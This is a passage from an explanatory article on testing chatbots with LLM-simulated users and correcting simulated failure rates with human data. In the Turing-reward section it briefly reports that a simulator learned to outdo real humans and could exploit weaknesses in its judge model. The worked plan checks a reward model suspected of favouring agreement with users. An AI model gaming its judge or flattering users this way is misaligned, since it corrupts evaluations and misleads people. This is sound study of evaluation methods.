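Zhu and colleagues' most useful finding for a developer is that models exaggerate instructions about behaviour. Some tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, include lines such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. A developer who writes "You hate being corrected" could get a theatrical simulated user from one model and a mildly annoyed one from another. Zhu and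 colleagues report that examples of the person's own writing help by showing the model how strongly to express the behaviour.

Giving the simulators real profiles lowered the assistant's success rate by about 3 percentage points on average, although the rate rose with some simulators. Zhu and colleagues consider this a more realistic test, but they did not have people attempt the tasks for comparison. Some failures happened because the simulator followed its profile at the expense of the task. For example, one terse simulated customer should have named two reservations but asked the assistant to cancel them "as listed", and the assistant cancelled four.

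The profiles also cover some people much better than others. Only 38 belong to people identified as 55 or over, so the profiles are of little use for simulating Marta.

### Training a simulator to pass for the user

Another approach is to train the simulator on human replies. *HumanLM* rewards a model for replies that resemble the real person's in respects such as opinion and emotion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object that the same person could have replied in many other ways. They instead reward the simulator for passing as that person.

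During training, a language model sees the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is:

reward = [min(s, 5) − 1] / 6

The cap at 5 means the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the real person, which it learned to do in early trials without the cap.

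Wang and colleagues trained the same small model in three ways and recruited 360 people to pick out the real reply. The table shows how often these people picked the simulated reply instead, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. 50 per cent means they could not tell the difference.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real replies | 49% | 41% |
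| Imitation, then a similarity reward adapted from HumanLM | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward did significantly better than the similarity reward in chatbot conversations, but not on Reddit. However, a score of 57 per cent isn't necessarily better than 50, because it means people mistook the simulated reply for the real one more often than they recognised the real one. The simulator may have learned how people expect a user to sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a simulator could exploit weaknesses in the language model that judges it.

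A simulator can also pass for human without saying what the person it simulates would say. One version trained with the Turing reward scored only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity to people's actual chat messages. A low score is partly unavoidable, because real users often change direction in ways no simulator could predict. Even so, a score this low gives little reason to trust the simulator's opinion of an answer.

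### Asking for the whole distribution

A developer can ask the model what share of people would choose each answer, instead of simulating 1,000 people one at a time. Özkan tested a version of this method, called Verbalized Sampling, on the Turkish part of the World Values Survey. The overlap between simulated and real distributions rose by about 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale for three models from different families.

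But the method overcorrected for the lack of variety, raising the flattening ratio from 0.40–0.56 to 1.26–1.37. An adjustment that kept the average the same lowered the ratio to 1.11 in one test. A developer needs human answers to know how much to adjust.

Some of the accuracy may also come from recall of published results. When Özkan used the method to predict the result of a past national election, the prediction was closer to the official result than survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted. Özkan attributes this to recall. Recall can't help a model predict how people want a chatbot to respond when they have missed a brother's wedding, because no result has been published.

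A distribution of answers also doesn't provide individual users for a conversation. The developer can assign answers from it to simulated people, but when Bang and colleagues matched the simulated totals for each question to the human totals, opinions on unrelated issues were still too strongly correlated.

Özkan also tested whether personas based on survey answers would make believable choices when booking a flight. In 60 runs, 80 per cent chose the cheapest option. Personas with high incomes paid for comfort 32 per cent of the time and those with middle incomes 7 per cent, so income had some effect. Without data from real people booking the same flights, we can't tell whether the effect was the right size.

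None of these studies tested whether the improved simulator would choose the same chatbot answer as the person it simulated. RealUserSim and the Turing reward aimed at resemblance to real users, and Özkan tested survey answers and bookings. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that people preferred a writing assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real messages. This suggests that realistic simulated users are better for training an assistant, but it doesn't suggest that their judgements can serve as the reference.

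### Confirming selected findings

Checking selected failures on people is simpler, but the human checks can be wrong too. Recall the 46 leads about a reward model, of which 8 were real. Suppose each human study has an 80 per cent chance of confirming a real failure and a 5 per cent chance of confirming a false one. The expected number of confirmed leads is:

8 × 0.8 + 38 × 0.05 = 6.4 + 1.9 = 8.3

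Nearly a quarter of the confirmed leads would be false. If the developer repeated the studies on new people and kept only the leads confirmed twice, she would expect about 5 real failures and 0.1 false ones. She would lose one more real failure, but almost all the remaining leads would be real.

She also needs to test the worst failure on new people to measure how serious it is. If she shows 20 replies to small groups and picks the one rated most persuasive, chance will have inflated its rating, just as simulator error inflates the top score in a simulated search.

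### Correcting a failure rate

The developer can estimate a failure rate by combining many simulated results with a few human ones. Suppose she is testing the assistant tuned on her reward model, and counts a conversation as a failure if it leaves the user more confident of a false belief. She simulates 20,000 of her users from their profiles, and the simulated failure rate is 2 per cent.

She then chooses 200 other users at random. Each user has a conversation with the assistant, and so does that user's digital twin. These users are her matched cases, because each has both a human result and a simulated one. The failure rate is 9 per cent for the people and 3 per cent for their twins.

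Let Y be 1 if the conversation with the real user fails and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be the result for the twin. If E stands for the average across all her users, then:

E[Y] = E[Ŷ] + E[Y − Ŷ]

This is true however bad the simulator is, because the two Ŷ terms cancel. The developer can estimate the first term on the right from the 20,000 simulated users and the second from the matched cases:

2% + (9% − 3%) = 8%

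This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It assumes the people and the simulated users come from the same population, and that the simulator was not trained on the matched cases. Unlike a test that simply replaces people with simulated users, it does not require the simulator's errors to be small or unrelated to anything else.

The uncertainty depends on whether the twins fail in the same cases as their people. Suppose that 4 of the 6 people whose twins failed also failed. The difference Y − Ŷ is then 1 for 14 people, −1 for 2 and 0 for the other 184. Its variance is 16/200 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the standard error of the corrected rate is:

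√(0.0764 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0196

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 3.8 percentage points, so the failure rate is probably between about 4 and 12 per cent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 matched cases, so simulating another million users would hardly reduce it.

Without the simulation, the 200 people give an estimate of 9 per cent with a margin of 4.0 points. The human data corrected a simulated figure that was far too low, but using the simulation as well added very little. If only 1 of the 6 people whose twins failed had also failed, the margin with the simulation would have been 4.5 points, and the developer would have done better to ignore the simulation.

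### How much the simulation adds

A later version of the method avoids that problem by giving the simulation only as much weight as it deserves:

corrected rate = human rate − λ × (simulated rate for matched cases − simulated rate for all simulated users)

With λ = 0, the simulation has no effect. With λ = 1, the result is the same as before. If the number of simulated users is unlimited and the number of people is n, the variance of the corrected rate is:

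[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, Ŷ) + λ² Var(Ŷ)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ). Substituting that value, and writing r for the correlation between the human and simulated results, gives:

Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n

An estimate from n people alone would have a variance of Var(Y) / n. The developer's estimate is therefore as precise as one from n / (1 − r²) people, her effective sample size. This holds only approximately in practice, because she has to estimate λ, and a small sample may give her a poor estimate of it.

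| Correlation between people and twins | Effective sample from 200 people | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 228 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 267 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 392 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 426% |

In the example, r is about 0.35 and the best λ is about 0.59, so the corrected rate is 9% − 0.59 × (3% − 2%) ≈ 8.4%. There is a simpler way to get the same result. Of the 6 people whose twins failed, 4 also failed, and of the other 194 people, 14 failed. Weighting these two rates by the 2 and 98 per cent of simulated users in each group gives:

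0.02 × 4/6 + 0.98 × 14/194 ≈ 0.084

With a correlation of 0.2, the average in the large comparison of digital twins, the whole simulation would be worth eight more people. A low simulated failure rate also limits how high the correlation can be. If 9 per cent of people and 3 per cent of twins fail, the correlation can't exceed 0.56, even if every failing twin corresponds to a person who also fails. The simulation would then be worth at most about 45 per cent more people.

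Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, extended this approach and showed how to choose between a few expensive human answers and many cheap simulated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to the study's 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. By the formula above, adjusted for the limited number of simulated decisions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even unlimited simulation would have raised the effective sample only to about 11,400. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues that used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and increased the effective sample by up to 14 per cent.

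Such gains are still worth having when human answers are expensive. For the moral dilemmas, simulation would save money if 100,000 simulated decisions cost less than 1,275 human ones. But Hullman and colleagues point out that the human data needed to correct a simulator may already be enough to answer the researcher's question.

Better simulators would increase the gain, but people's own inconsistency limits it. Suppose people answer the same question twice and their answers correlate at 0.57. Even a twin that perfectly predicted each person's chance of giving each answer would have r² = 0.57, because it couldn't predict which answer the person would give on a particular day. The effective sample would be 1 / (1 − 0.57), or about 2.3, times the number of people.

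### How many people a simulator is worth

Prediction-powered inference needs human answers to the developer's exact question. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) works out how much we can learn about a new question from simulated answers when we have human answers only to similar questions.

For each older question, Huang and colleagues take k simulated answers, calculate a confidence interval for their average, and check whether it contains the human average. When k is small, the intervals are wide and nearly all of them contain the human average. As k grows, the intervals narrow around the simulated average and more of them miss the human one. They choose the largest k at which the intervals still miss rarely enough, then divide it by 2 to allow for extra width they built into the intervals. The result estimates how many randomly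 chosen people would provide as much information as the simulator.

On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school maths questions, each model's answers were as informative as those of around 20 people or fewer.

For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split, a random sample of 58 people gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Applying the ordinary formula to 10,000 simulated people would give a misleading margin of 1 point.

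All eight models are well behind the strongest available now, and a newer model doesn't always stand in for more human respondents. On the opinion questions, GPT-5 mini ranked below GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of respondents a model can stand in for also depends on the prompt, and it can be misleading if the new question is unlike the old ones. A developer could calculate this number for her own simulator if she had a few hundred pairs of answers that many users have compared.

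### Cases that the correction doesn't cover

A developer can't use the results of a search for failures as her matched cases. Suppose she picks 200 simulated users with whom the assistant failed, and finds that it fails with 40 per cent of the corresponding real people. If she treated these as a random sample, her corrected failure rate would be:

2% + (40% − 100%) = −58%

The result is impossible because the search selected cases in which the simulator predicted failure, and the simulator overstates the problem in those cases. It may well understate the problem in the cases the search left out. A less extreme selection would cause the same kind of error, but the result might look plausible.

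A researcher can favour suspicious cases if she knows each case's chance of being chosen. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Egami and colleagues that weights each human result by the inverse of that chance, so a case with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 cases. Every case she wants to draw conclusions about must have had some chance of being chosen. A search can't give that chance to messages the simulator never wrote.

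The corrected figure also applies only to the kind of people she tested. If all 200 came from a paid survey site, she has estimated the failure rate for people who take paid surveys. She may be able to reweight them to resemble her users, but only by characteristics she has recorded. An overall correction can also be wrong for each group. The 6 points she added could be the average of 12 points for people who left school at sixteen and zero for everyone else, if the two groups are the same size. To correct each group separately, she would need to test enough people from both.

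Rare failures require far more human data. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half its size, the developer would need about 15,000 people. If the results for people and their twins had a correlation of 0.7, she would still need about 7,800. If the failure never occurs with simulated users, the simulation can't reduce the original 15,000.

For a rare but serious failure, she will usually do better to look for examples that experts can check than to estimate a rate.

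### A worked test plan

The developer in the running example suspects that her reward model overvalues agreement. She can mark the errors about false beliefs without human preferences, so she spends her budget on matters of judgement. Her 150 invented cases can suggest what to look for but can't support an estimate for real users, so she starts with 5,000 randomly chosen messages in which consenting users asked for an opinion. For each message, she prepares one answer that agrees and one that disagrees, and the reward model scores both.

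The researcher simulates the writer of each message, using what she knows about that person, and has the simulated writer choose an answer. She tests any changes to the prompts on a separate group of users first. With the final prompt, the simulated writer rejects the reward model's choice for 1,000 messages and accepts it for 4,000.

She then selects 200 messages at random from each group and asks the people who wrote them to choose between the same two answers, shown in random order. Including messages on which the simulator and reward model agree gives her a chance of finding errors they share.

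| Simulated writer's response to the reward model's choice | Messages | Real writers asked | Real writers who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| Accepted | 4,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) |

The 400 people rejected the reward model's choice 35 per cent of the time, but that figure is too high because half of them came from the smaller, more suspicious group. Weighting each group by its share of the messages gives:

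0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.23

The standard error is:

√(0.2² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.8² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.021

So users would reject the reward model's choice for about 23 per cent of such messages, give or take 4 percentage points. More than half of those cases are messages where the simulated writer accepted the choice. She would have missed these if she had sent people only the messages where the simulated writer disagreed with the reward model.

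Choosing 400 messages at random would have given almost the same margin of error. The benefit of the simulation here is that she found 140 failures instead of about 92, which gives her more material for working out what went wrong. If she cared only about the estimate, she would do better to choose about 100 messages from the suspicious group and 300 from the other.

She still has to check the direction of the errors, so she repeats the calculation for cases where the reward model chose agreement and the writer did not, and then for the reverse. If the first rate is 17 per cent and the second 6 per cent, the reward model chooses agreement 11 points more often than users do, which supports her suspicion. If the two rates are equal, the model is often wrong about what people want but has no overall bias towards agreement.

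Separately, she can search for the messages that produce the worst results and test those on new people. She should report these failures individually and leave them out of the 23 per cent. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software for combining human results with model predictions. She could use it to compare two assistants in a randomised experiment.

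Her report should give the human result for each group, the corrected rate and its margin of error. It should also identify the simulator and prompt, explain how she chose the messages, and say how many of the writers she contacted replied. If half of them didn't reply, the estimate may not apply to people who don't answer such requests. Hullman and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish how they used simulations to choose what to test, alongside the final human results. Other developers could then see how often simulated rankings had identified real failures.

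She can reuse the 400 human choices when she changes the reward model, because people chose between fixed pairs of answers and the new version can score the same pairs. But she has to keep those choices out of its training data, and replace them if she starts making changes to improve her score on them.
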